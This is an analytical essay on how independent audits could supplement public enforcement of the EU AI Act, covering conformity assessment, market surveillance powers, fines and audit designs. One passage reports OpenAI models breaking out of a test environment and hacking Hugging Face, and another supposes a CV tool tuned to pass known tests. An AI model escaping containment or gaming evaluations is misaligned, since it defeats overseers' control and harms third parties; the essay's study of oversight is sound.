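# Independent Third-Party Audits as a Supplement to Public Enforcement of AI Regulation

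## Market surveillance, conformity assessment and audit

In an independent audit of an AI system, a party that neither made nor uses the system systematically compares evidence about it with stated criteria. Such audits are one way to find out whether companies follow AI product rules, the legal requirements an AI system must meet before anyone may sell or use it. The usual way is public enforcement, in which state authorities check products already on the market and can order a company to correct a product, withdraw it or pay a fine.

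The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, relies mainly on public enforcement. Most providers of systems it classes as high-risk may certify their own compliance before selling them. Independent auditors could help fill the gap between this self-certification and the authority's later check. The size of that gap depends on the kind of system and on some fairly technical features of EU product law.

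### How EU product law works

The AI Act is modelled on product safety law. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, trace the model to the "New Approach" of 1985, when European lawmakers stopped trying to write every technical detail into legislation. Instead, lawmakers set general requirements, and standards bodies work out what meeting them involves. The EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices in much the same way.

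Articles 8 to 15 set out the general requirements for high-risk AI. A provider must manage risks, govern its data, keep technical documentation and logs, make the system transparent to its users, allow for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These articles do not specify an acceptable error rate. The benchmark is the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which Micklitz and Sartor identify as the least strict of three levels in European risk regulation. The two stricter levels refer to the state of science and technology, and to the state of science alone.

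Engineers are supposed to learn how to meet the law's requirements from a harmonised standard, which the Commission asks the European standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC, to write. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows the cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but Micklitz and Sartor think the incentive is strong enough to make it binding in practice.

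If standards come late or fall short, the Commission may write its own "common specifications". Civil society groups tend to prefer this public route. Micklitz and Sartor are doubtful, because the digital industry holds most of the expertise and the authorities would have to rely on it anyway.

Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. The provider must both comply and be able to demonstrate how. It then attaches the CE marking, which allows the product to be sold throughout the EU. The marking is the provider's own statement that the product conforms, whether or not an outside body has examined it, though buyers sometimes mistake it for government approval.

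Market surveillance starts once the product is on sale. An authority may ask for the documentation, evaluate the system and impose penalties.

### Who does what

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Under the amended Act, set out in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company is the provider because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The employer that uses the tool is the deployer. Deployers have lighter duties, such as arranging human oversight, keeping logs for at least six months and reporting serious incidents. An employer that puts its own name on the tool, or substantially modifies it, takes on the duties of a provider.

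Each member state must appoint at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, distinguishes them by when they act. The notifying authority acts before an AI system is sold, and the market surveillance authority acts afterwards. The notifying authority does not assess AI systems itself. It designates the organisations that do and reports them to the Commission and the other member states, after which they are called notified bodies. A notified body may be public or private, but must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses.

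The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also made the Office the market surveillance authority for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group, including AI in medical devices and critical infrastructure. So if the CV tool came from the company that trained the language model it runs on, the AI Office would supervise that company, while a national authority would supervise an unrelated employer using the tool.

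### What makes a check an audit

Checks differ in who carries them out. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party check, a customer examines it, as when an employer tests the CV tool before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither seller nor buyer. A second-party check has some value because the employer wants a tool that works. But rejected applicants have no part in the purchase, and neither the provider nor the employer loses much if the tool wrongly turns them away. This is the main reason for wanting a third party. The term "third-party" does not specify who chooses and pays the examiner.

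An independent audit differs from other third-party checks largely because it applies stated criteria. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as how often the CV tool changes a candidate's rank when only the name on the CV changes. An auditor can use the resulting number as evidence, but someone must first specify how large a change is too large.

In red teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave, using any method they can think of. One success proves that the system has a weakness, but a week without one proves little because the testers were not working through a list of requirements. Developers often have their own staff do both evaluations and red teaming.

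Certification is a formal statement that a product or management system meets certain criteria. Third parties often issue it based on an audit, but an audit can also end in a list of shortcomings and no certificate. A notified body under the AI Act both audits and certifies, since it examines evidence against the Act's requirements and then issues or refuses a certificate.

An official inspection and an audit can involve the same questions and documents, but they differ in legal power. An inspector acts for the state, can enter premises under conditions set by law, and works for an authority that can take the product off the market. An auditor sees only what a contract or statute allows, and someone else has to act on the findings.

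### Three systems on their way to market

For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, no outside body is involved in approving the system before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and migration, while Annex I lists existing product laws, such as the one on medical devices. The route to market depends on which annex covers the system and, for Annex III, on which category of use it falls under.

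#### A CV-screening tool

FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, gives employment screening as a first example of an Annex III system. Employment falls under points 2 to 8 of that annex, and the European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers of all systems under those points to use internal control, a procedure that does not involve a notified body.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, uses its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies the design and development process. These are all first-party checks. The company may do them very well, but no outsider has to read the documentation before the tool starts ranking applicants.

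The provider even makes the first assessment of whether an Annex III system is high-risk. Under certain conditions, a system that poses no significant risk of harm can fall outside the high-risk class. The provider documents its assessment and registers the system in an EU database, and authorities may ask to see the reasoning.

A cautious company could still hire an auditor. The audit might reassure customers, but under Article 43 it would not replace internal control or add to its legal effect. A notified body could not conduct the audit in its official capacity either. When a state designates a notified body, it uses a list of codes to specify which systems the body may assess. The European Parliament and Council wrote that list into the Act in 2026, and biometrics is the only Annex III use on it.

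#### A remote biometric identification system

A remote biometric identification system recognises people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The Act bans some biometric uses. The rest fall under point 1 of Annex III, the only point in that annex for which a notified body may carry out the conformity assessment.

Whether a provider must use a notified body depends on standards. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards covering the requirements, or has applied common specifications, may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if no standards or specifications are available, or if it has applied only part of a standard. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

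Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. It keeps the quality management system under surveillance afterwards, with periodic audits. The provider can normally choose any notified body, but when the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Any outside check of a face-recognition system meant for the police therefore comes from the state before the system is sold.

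This arrangement rewards providers for following standards, but it also reduces outside checking as the standards improve. That makes sense if the main danger is vague requirements, but not if the worry is that companies will misreport how well they followed a clear standard, because the notified body is no longer involved just when it would have a clear standard to check against.

#### An AI component of a medical device

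Infusion pump software that stops the flow when it detects a dangerous dose is high-risk under the Annex I route only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component, meaning that it is meant to prevent or reduce a danger to health or safety, or that its failure would create one. Second, medical device law must require a third-party assessment of the pump. Software that only makes the pump more convenient to operate does not qualify unless its failure would endanger someone.

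The manufacturer then follows the procedure in the medical device law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment, which must also cover the quality management system. A notified body already working under the device law may assess the AI requirements too, if its earlier designation process covered certain AI Act conditions for such bodies. It must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

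Micklitz and Sartor give medical products as an example of goods whose manufacturers must involve a certification body. But the European Parliament and Council made explicit in 2026 that a manufacturer need not choose a third-party procedure only because its product contains high-risk AI. Where a product law allows a manufacturer to reach the market without a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements as well as the product's own.

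The AI part of these assessments may shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases. The amending law removed machinery from this route entirely, and the Commission is to add matching AI requirements to the machinery regulation.

#### The odd result

Micklitz and Sartor call the outcome of the three routes paradoxical because outside assessment has a role where AI is added to a familiar product, but practically none for new stand-alone systems, which carry a greater risk of the psychological, economic and fundamental-rights harms that the Act addresses. Independent assessors have reviewed infusion pumps for years, while the maker of a CV-ranking tool assesses its own compliance, even though the tool may affect thousands of applicants who never learn that it exists.

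There is a practical case for the difference, since assessors already existed for medical devices but not for recruitment software. Lawmakers also had some reason to rely on companies, which are closer to their own products than any authority and can notice faults first. Micklitz and Sartor grant this but point out that a company needs a strong motive to act on what it finds, and that such a motive "is not self-evident".

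The choice can at least be reversed without a new law, because Article 43 empowers the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the other Annex III uses. In deciding whether to do so, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It is hard to judge how well internal control prevents harm without outsiders examining systems that have gone through it, which is an argument for examining at least a sample.

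Under every route, a substantial modification after the first sale requires a new assessment. Such a modification is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Changes that a system makes as it continues to learn are exempt if the provider described them in advance. For the CV tool, the company again makes the first judgement, here on whether its latest update was substantial.

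### Why the rules start later than planned

None of these routes is compulsory yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including the CV tool and the face-recognition system, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, including the infusion pump.

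The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, and a provider may go on selling new units of an unchanged model. A company that launches its CV tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore sell it for years without any conformity assessment. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

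The lawmakers said they postponed the date mainly because the standards were late and because the national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were not ready on time. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs more than was justified. The European Commission had reported the same problems when it proposed the amendments in November 2025, after consulting companies and other stakeholders.

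The standards have been delayed. According to a Council of the European Union timeline, the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. That deadline later moved to August 2026, the month the requirements were due to take effect, and the projected delivery was later still. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they described as an exceptional and temporary measure. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, they would skip the formal vote and address any comments in the next version.

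The CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management for the EU AI Act took effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still under development.

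The missing standards matter most for the face-recognition system. Its provider may choose internal control only if it has applied standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A quality management standard doesn't meet this condition, because quality management falls under Article 17. Unless the missing standards or common specifications arrive before December 2027, every new biometric system on the Annex III list will need a notified body. The CV tool's provider will use internal control, with no outside check, whether or not the standards arrive, but without them it will have less guidance on what to check.

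The speed of standard-setting has also raised doubts about how the standards are developed. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write them. The request matters beyond procedure because a standard can determine both what a requirement means and whether anyone outside the company checks that it is met.

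Member states were also late in designating their authorities. They had until 2 August 2025 to do so and to name a single point of contact for each country, but in March 2026 Marcelin found only eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act presented assessment before sale and "strong" enforcement afterwards as two parts of one scheme. For a CV-screening tool, the provider carries out the assessment alone, so enforcement is the only part that involves anyone else.

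## Whether public authorities can enforce AI product rules alone

No authority has yet enforced the high-risk rules, because they take effect only in December 2027. Any prediction of how well public enforcement will work therefore rests on the authorities' powers, how ready they are to use them, and analogies with the regulation of cars, consumer goods and factories. The powers are broad, but there are doubts about who will use them and how an official would come to suspect a breach.

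### What the authorities may do

Suppose an official at a national market surveillance authority suspects that the CV-screening tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Article 74 of the AI Act entitles the official to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the tool. The official may also ask for the source code on two conditions, according to the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Access must be necessary to assess whether the tool conforms, and the official must have exhausted the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

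Most of the other powers come from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of goods. Under Article 14, an authority can open an investigation on its own initiative, inspect premises without notice, and buy a product under a false identity and take it apart. It can order the provider to correct the product, and can withdraw or recall it if the provider does not. The AI Act lets authorities use some of these powers remotely, and lets them act against a system that presents a risk even if it meets every requirement.

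The maximum fine for most breaches is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this concession to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category.

The same amending law set out the AI Office's powers over the AI systems it supervises, in the new Articles 75 to 75d. The Office has all the powers of a national authority, with a more detailed procedure for using them. A company may decline a "simple request" for information, but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. If the Office asks by formal decision, the company must answer. The Office's officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's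 permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, so it is of limited use against a company whose engineers work in California.

If the Office finds a breach, it first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company may offer commitments, which the Office can make binding, and the Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them or has supplied misleading information. Otherwise the Office can order changes, impose a fine and add periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply. It must publish these decisions.

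The AI Office has separate powers over general-purpose models, and press reports about "AI Act enforcement" usually concern these. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps, in which the Office can request documentation, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and finally require the company to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

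| | National authority, AI systems | AI Office, AI systems | AI Office, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | CV tool from an independent software company | CV tool from the company that trained the underlying model | The underlying model itself |
| Main provisions | Article 74; Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 | Articles 75 to 75d | Articles 91 to 93 and 101 |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
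| Start of the main requirements | December 2027 (Annex III), August 2028 (Annex I) | December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The argument that these powers will not be enough has four premises. First, authorities lack the staff and skills to use them. Second, breaches are invisible from outside, so officials do not know where to look. Third, systems change after sale, so a check soon goes out of date. Fourth, most providers assess their own systems, so no independent party examines those systems before the authority does. If all four hold, many breaches will go unnoticed and some companies will find it profitable to risk breaking the rules.

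### Staff and skills

Marcelin's March 2026 count of eight national contact points out of 27 is a rough measure of readiness. In the European Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) are marked as awaiting final adoption of the national decision. The list also has blanks for Finland and Hungary, even though both had already passed the necessary legislation.

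The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, keeps a fuller count based on national laws and announcements. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another twelve had designated one of the two, published a draft law or announced a plan. The other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated no authority. The twelve included Germany and France, whose parliaments had not yet passed the necessary laws.

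Supervision may have gaps even after a country designates an authority. The Institute lists Denmark among the nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025. When the Act's transparency rules began to apply a year later, the responsible Danish ministry said it was still working out who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government's bill to settle the matter had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. The Danish industry federation complained because companies could not put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and wanted an authority that could at least advise them.

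CMS's count is very different, at about 2,000 market surveillance authorities. It includes the bodies that already supervise ordinary products and sectors and will have a role when those involve AI, such as the Hellenic Recycling Agency in Greece and a regional economic inspectorate in Madeira. Each can demand source code within its own field, but CMS doubts that most could understand it. CMS has companies as clients and also objects to the power as disproportionate, but its practical point is hard to dispute, since one authority with twenty machine-learning specialists could do more enforcement than 2,000 authorities with none.

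The published staffing figures mostly cover staff who oversee AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit for frontier models at 36 people in late July. Before then, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the whole AI Office had more than 140 staff and its safety unit more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* count of about 40 from 27 September. Vacancies or different ways of counting the unit's members could explain these small differences.

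None of these people has the job of checking CV tools. Their workload matters because the Office now also supervises AI systems, a task lawmakers gave it without a fixed budget. The amending law provides that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to hire 53 more people to handle central enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out systems under supervision.

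In 2026, public authorities lacked the capacity to enforce the rules alone, at least where anyone had counted their staff. That may be less true by December 2027, because the postponement gave governments another sixteen months to pass laws and hire people, although several had made little use of the previous two years. No source gives a Europe-wide figure for national staff able to test an AI system, which is the number that would matter most for the CV tool.

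### Breaches that outsiders cannot see

A person can see a loose part on a toy, but a job applicant turned down by a biased CV-screening tool sees only one rejection, which would look much the same if the tool were fair. Finding out that the tool ranks women lower requires comparing many applications or running matched pairs of CVs through it, and the applicant can do neither. Other breaches, such as careless selection of training data, may not be visible in any single output.

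A public authority is better placed to find faults because it can demand a provider's data sets. But it has to choose which provider to ask, and that is difficult because a company that has concealed a fault, or never looked for one, will have tidy documentation.

In the best-known case of a hidden breach, Volkswagen used software to pass official laboratory emissions tests for years. The software, installed in diesel cars sold in the United States from the 2009 model year, detected when a car was being tested. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

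In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit. Neither group was looking for fraud. The two Volkswagens went far over the emissions limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Californian and federal regulators then spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesel cars for the next model year. About 11 million cars worldwide carried the deceptive software.

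In this case, outside engineers measured the cars' emissions and the authorities put pressure on the company. The engineers had no power to stop sales, and the regulators, who did, had relied for years on a test whose conditions the company knew. This is a good argument for combining independent examination with public enforcement, but the case also gives reason not to trust third parties automatically. In Europe, a car needs approval from a national authority before sale, usually based on tests conducted or supervised by an independent technical service. Those tests also missed the deception because they followed the same kind of fixed laboratory routine. The West Virginia engineers succeeded because they tested the cars in a way the manufacturer had not prepared for.

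This was a single case, famous because the breach was so large, so it does not show how common hidden breaches are. But the same method would be easy to use with AI, since a provider could configure a CV tool to behave correctly on the kind of test CVs an authority is known to use.

Officials have already had to depend on a company's own disclosure to learn of an incident involving AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. More staff would not necessarily have helped. Uuk, again citing the *New York Times*, notes that the Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the rules covered the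 incident.

### Systems that change after sale

A software company can alter a CV tool every week, whereas a car model stays much the same for years. CMS points out that the source code of an AI system may change continuously, so an official who obtains it may be reading a version that employers no longer use. If the tool relies on another company's language model, an update to that model may also change the rankings without any work by the tool's provider.

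The Act partly addresses this by requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authority and follow a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027. These measures all depend on the provider to notice the change or harm and judge it correctly. They work best when a fault is obvious, as when a medical device injures someone, and less well when a ranking drifts by a few places.

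An inspection of an AI product goes out of date as the company releases new versions, but this supports independent audits less than people sometimes suppose, because an annual audit is also out of date for much of the year. Either an auditor or an inspector could reduce the problem by examining how the company tests each new version before releasing it. Audits help here mainly because they are more frequent, since a company might have one every year and never meet an inspector.

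### Providers that assess themselves

Most providers of high-risk AI systems will assess themselves, but that does not mean they will do it badly. Manufacturers of many consumer goods may also declare their own conformity, so those goods offer some evidence of how well self-assessment works. When the European Commission proposed the present market surveillance law in December 2017, it reported that 32 per cent of inspected toys and 58 per cent of inspected electronics failed to meet EU requirements on safety or consumer information. These high rates overstate the problem because inspectors pick products they already suspect, and because a missing address on a label counts as a failure just as a dangerous defect does.

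The same figures included a 40 per cent failure rate for personal protective equipment, such as helmets and safety harnesses. Much of that equipment must pass an examination by a notified body before sale. The rates for different products are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that an outside check before sale ensures compliance. Some of the products that failed will have changed after approval or never gone through the required procedure.

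The CV tool's provider must also decide whether its accuracy is "suitable" and its risks are acceptable, while most of the standards that would define these terms are still missing. An honest company could reach a lenient answer by reading a vague requirement in its own favour. An outside examiner would have to interpret the same requirement, but without the same interest in the result.

### When a fine deters

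A company that weighs up whether to break a rule compares what it would gain with what it expects to lose. The economist Gary Becker made this the standard way to analyse punishment in 1968. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that an authority detects the breach and imposes the fine, F is the amount of the fine, and G is the gain from non-compliance.

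Suppose, using invented figures, that the provider of the CV tool could save 400,000 euros by skipping proper bias testing. If an authority had a 2 per cent chance of catching it and would fine it 5 million euros, the expected fine would be 0.02 × 5,000,000 = 100,000 euros. The provider would therefore gain 300,000 euros on average by skipping the testing.

Raising the chance of detection above 8 per cent, or the fine above 20 million euros, would restore the balance. But the Act limits the fine, and 3 per cent of turnover reaches 20 million euros only if a company's turnover is at least about 667 million. For smaller companies, the maximum fine is too small to restore the balance at a detection rate of 2 per cent.

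Fines are a weaker deterrent for small providers. A company with a turnover of 10 million euros faces a maximum fine of 300,000 euros for most breaches, because the lower of the two limits applies to it. That is less than the hypothetical gain of 400,000 euros, so the fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain. This is odd, given that much of the specialist recruitment software may well come from small companies. The lower limit is clearly meant to avoid bankrupting start-ups over paperwork, but it means the authority has to rely on other sanctions.

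An authority can also withdraw a product from the market, and a small company that loses its only product may lose far more than it would from any fine. F should include that loss, as well as lost customers and claims for damages. In the first example, a further loss of 15 million euros from withdrawal would bring the total to 20 million and the expected loss to 400,000, equal to the gain. The result is still sensitive to p, the figure we know least about.

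Nobody can say what p will be for AI systems. A 2025 Commission communication on e-commerce put the share of imported products that customs officers check for safety and compliance at about 0.008 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to the rate for AI, because billions of parcels arrive each year, whereas providers must register most high-risk systems under Annex III in a database, and a single check covers every copy of a tool. An authority with a few capable people could therefore examine a much larger share of CV-screening tools than of cheap phone chargers.

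Volkswagen's emissions scandal suggests that the probability of detection matters more for deterrence than the size of the penalty. The scandal has cost the company more than 30 billion euros in fines, compensation and repairs, so the penalties were hardly too small. Presumably the people responsible did not expect anyone to find out.

The formula does not cover companies that break the rules without knowing it. A provider that has never measured whether its tool disadvantages women cannot weigh the fine against the gain. Higher fines might make it check more carefully, but it mainly needs someone competent to examine the tool and explain the fault. I expect many breaches of the AI Act to be of this kind, and in these cases the argument for an outside examiner depends least on suspecting companies of deliberate wrongdoing.

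### More inspections in Gujarat

If detection is too rare, the simplest remedy is to inspect more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Of 960 industrial plants, a randomly chosen half had their inspections raised to the legal minimum, which the regulator had not been meeting. The other half were inspected as often as before.

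The extra visits happened, and plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify the worst polluters, those at five times the limit or more, or to impose costly penalties. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

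The researchers attribute this to how the regulator chose its targets. When officials decided which plants to inspect, they went to those they had reason to suspect were extreme polluters, and they reserved heavy penalties for such plants. The additional inspections went to randomly chosen plants, so most found modest violations that the regulator would not punish severely. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

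In terms of the formula, the programme raised the chance of detection but hardly changed the chance of a serious penalty. It is strong evidence, because chance decided which plants got the extra visits, and it should worry anyone who hopes that more checks of any kind will improve compliance. Auditors' reports could pile up unpunished just as the citations did. How far the result applies to AI is less clear. Gujarat's officials had visited these plants before and knew roughly which were the worst, whereas an authority starting work on recruitment software in 2027 will have no such history to draw on. (The same state was the site of a separate trial on who should pay auditors.)

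### How far public enforcement could improve

The evidence from Gujarat gives some support to defenders of public enforcement, since it suggests that a small authority can achieve a good deal if it picks its targets well. EU law already requires market surveillance authorities to choose their checks by risk. For AI, they can start from the database of high-risk systems. The database also lists systems whose providers have concluded that a listed use is not high-risk, and those entries would be an obvious place to look for mistakes. In 2026, however, the European Parliament and Council removed the summary of the provider's reasons from those entries. An authority can still request the full assessment, but it must first decide that an entry looks suspicious.

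Complaints could help with that choice. The European Commission calls them "an essential contribution" to enforcement, and any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority. 高 describes three channels that the Commission opened for the AI Office's own work: one for the public, one for companies that build on another company's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable for hidden breaches, because an employee can know about a breach that an applicant cannot detect. Members of the public can complain only if they can see the harm and have somewhere to report it. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's data ethics council, told B.T. that a citizen who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. New York City relies on complaints to enforce its hiring-algorithm law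 and has received hardly any.

Funding is less of an obstacle than it appears, at least for the AI Office, which may reclaim the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff time, from a company that does not comply. But the Office cannot charge for an investigation that finds no violation, and it has to employ investigators before it can recover any costs. Fines do not fund its work either, because they go into the general EU budget.

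Centralising enforcement would make it more even across countries. Christoph argues that having the Commission impose fines directly avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities share the work and some lack resources. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that the AI Act remains mostly decentralised and that enforcement may vary. Even after the 2026 amendments, a national authority still supervises a CV tool from an independent software company. Where the Office is in charge of a system, a national authority that suspects a breach can ask it to act. The Office may refuse, and it has up to four months to answer, which is a long time for job applicants to wait.

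The most direct alternative to third-party audits is to spend the money on public inspectors. Inspectors can enter premises and compel answers, and they have no client to please. The main difficulty is recruiting them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two of the Office's staff left in 2025 for the British government's AI safety institute, which started with more than double the Office's funding. Estimates of the staff the Office needs are well above what it has. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising models alone, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for 200 in the compliance and safety units.

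Independent audits would face this shortage too, because audit firms would recruit from the same small group of specialists. Christoph thinks outside evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. Evaluators for CV tools may be easier to find, since that work needs less specialized skills. Private firms can also pay higher salaries and pass the cost on to providers, and the AI Office may appoint outside auditors. Audits could therefore plausibly add examiners faster than governments can hire them, but those examiners would have no power to order a product off the market. In the six countries that had named no authority by June 2026, an auditor who found a breach would have had no national authority to report it to.

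## Ways to join independent audits to public enforcement

An auditor cannot order a provider to fix a faulty CV-screening tool, so the effect of an audit depends largely on how the law connects the auditor to the public authority. Some arrangements add to public enforcement, while others replace part of it and could leave job applicants with less protection than before.

Three questions help to tell a supplement from a substitute:

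1. Does the authority keep all its powers over a company that has had an audit?
2. Does the authority receive the findings, including unfavourable ones?
3. May the authority disregard a favourable audit and find a breach anyway?

An independent audit supplements public enforcement only if the public authority keeps its own powers; otherwise, the auditor replaces it. The authority also needs to see the findings, because an audit it never sees may improve the product but doesn't help officials decide where to look. If the authority must accept a favourable audit, a company can avoid enforcement by finding a lenient auditor.

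| Arrangement | Authority keeps its powers | Authority receives the findings | Authority may disregard a favourable audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before sale | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Periodic audits reported to the authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the law gives the audit a legal effect |
| Auditors working for the authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it may be awkward |
| Uncommissioned audits | Yes | Only if the auditor publishes or complains | Yes |
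| Licensed private verifiers | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

### Assessment before sale

The EU already uses this arrangement for some products. For example, a notified body may examine a face-recognition system and issue a certificate, but a market surveillance authority can still inspect the system and find a breach.

The findings reach officials less directly. Article 45 of the AI Act requires a notified body to tell the notifying authority which certificates it has issued, refused, restricted or withdrawn. If the market surveillance authority is a separate office, it may have to ask for the details before it can use them.

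In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Weizenbaum Institute, 2025), Berendt, Danos and colleagues propose mandatory outside audits for CV tools and the other Annex III uses that now need only internal control. They ask the German government to press the Commission for a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission can adopt under powers in the original law.

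Article 43 already gives the Commission the necessary power. The Commission would also have to add employment and the other uses to the list of systems that notified bodies may assess. The European Parliament and Council have allowed it to do this by delegated act since July 2026. Parliament or the Council could block either measure by objecting within three months.

This legal route is narrower than the proposal because a delegated act under Article 43 could only extend the notified-body procedure, while Berendt and colleagues count academics, journalists and affected communities as third parties alongside accredited bodies. They are also unclear about which systems they want audited. At one point they ask for all high-risk systems, and at another for those where internal assessment is insufficient. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company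 that could gain business from such a rule.

### Periodic audits reported to the authority

A law can also require a company to hire an auditor at regular intervals and let an authority see the report. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for very large online platforms. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a similar rule for large frontier developers. The governor had signalled he would sign it.

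The Illinois bill requires the developer to hire an auditor every year, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a related bill. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Illinois's Attorney General and emergency management agency may read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary.

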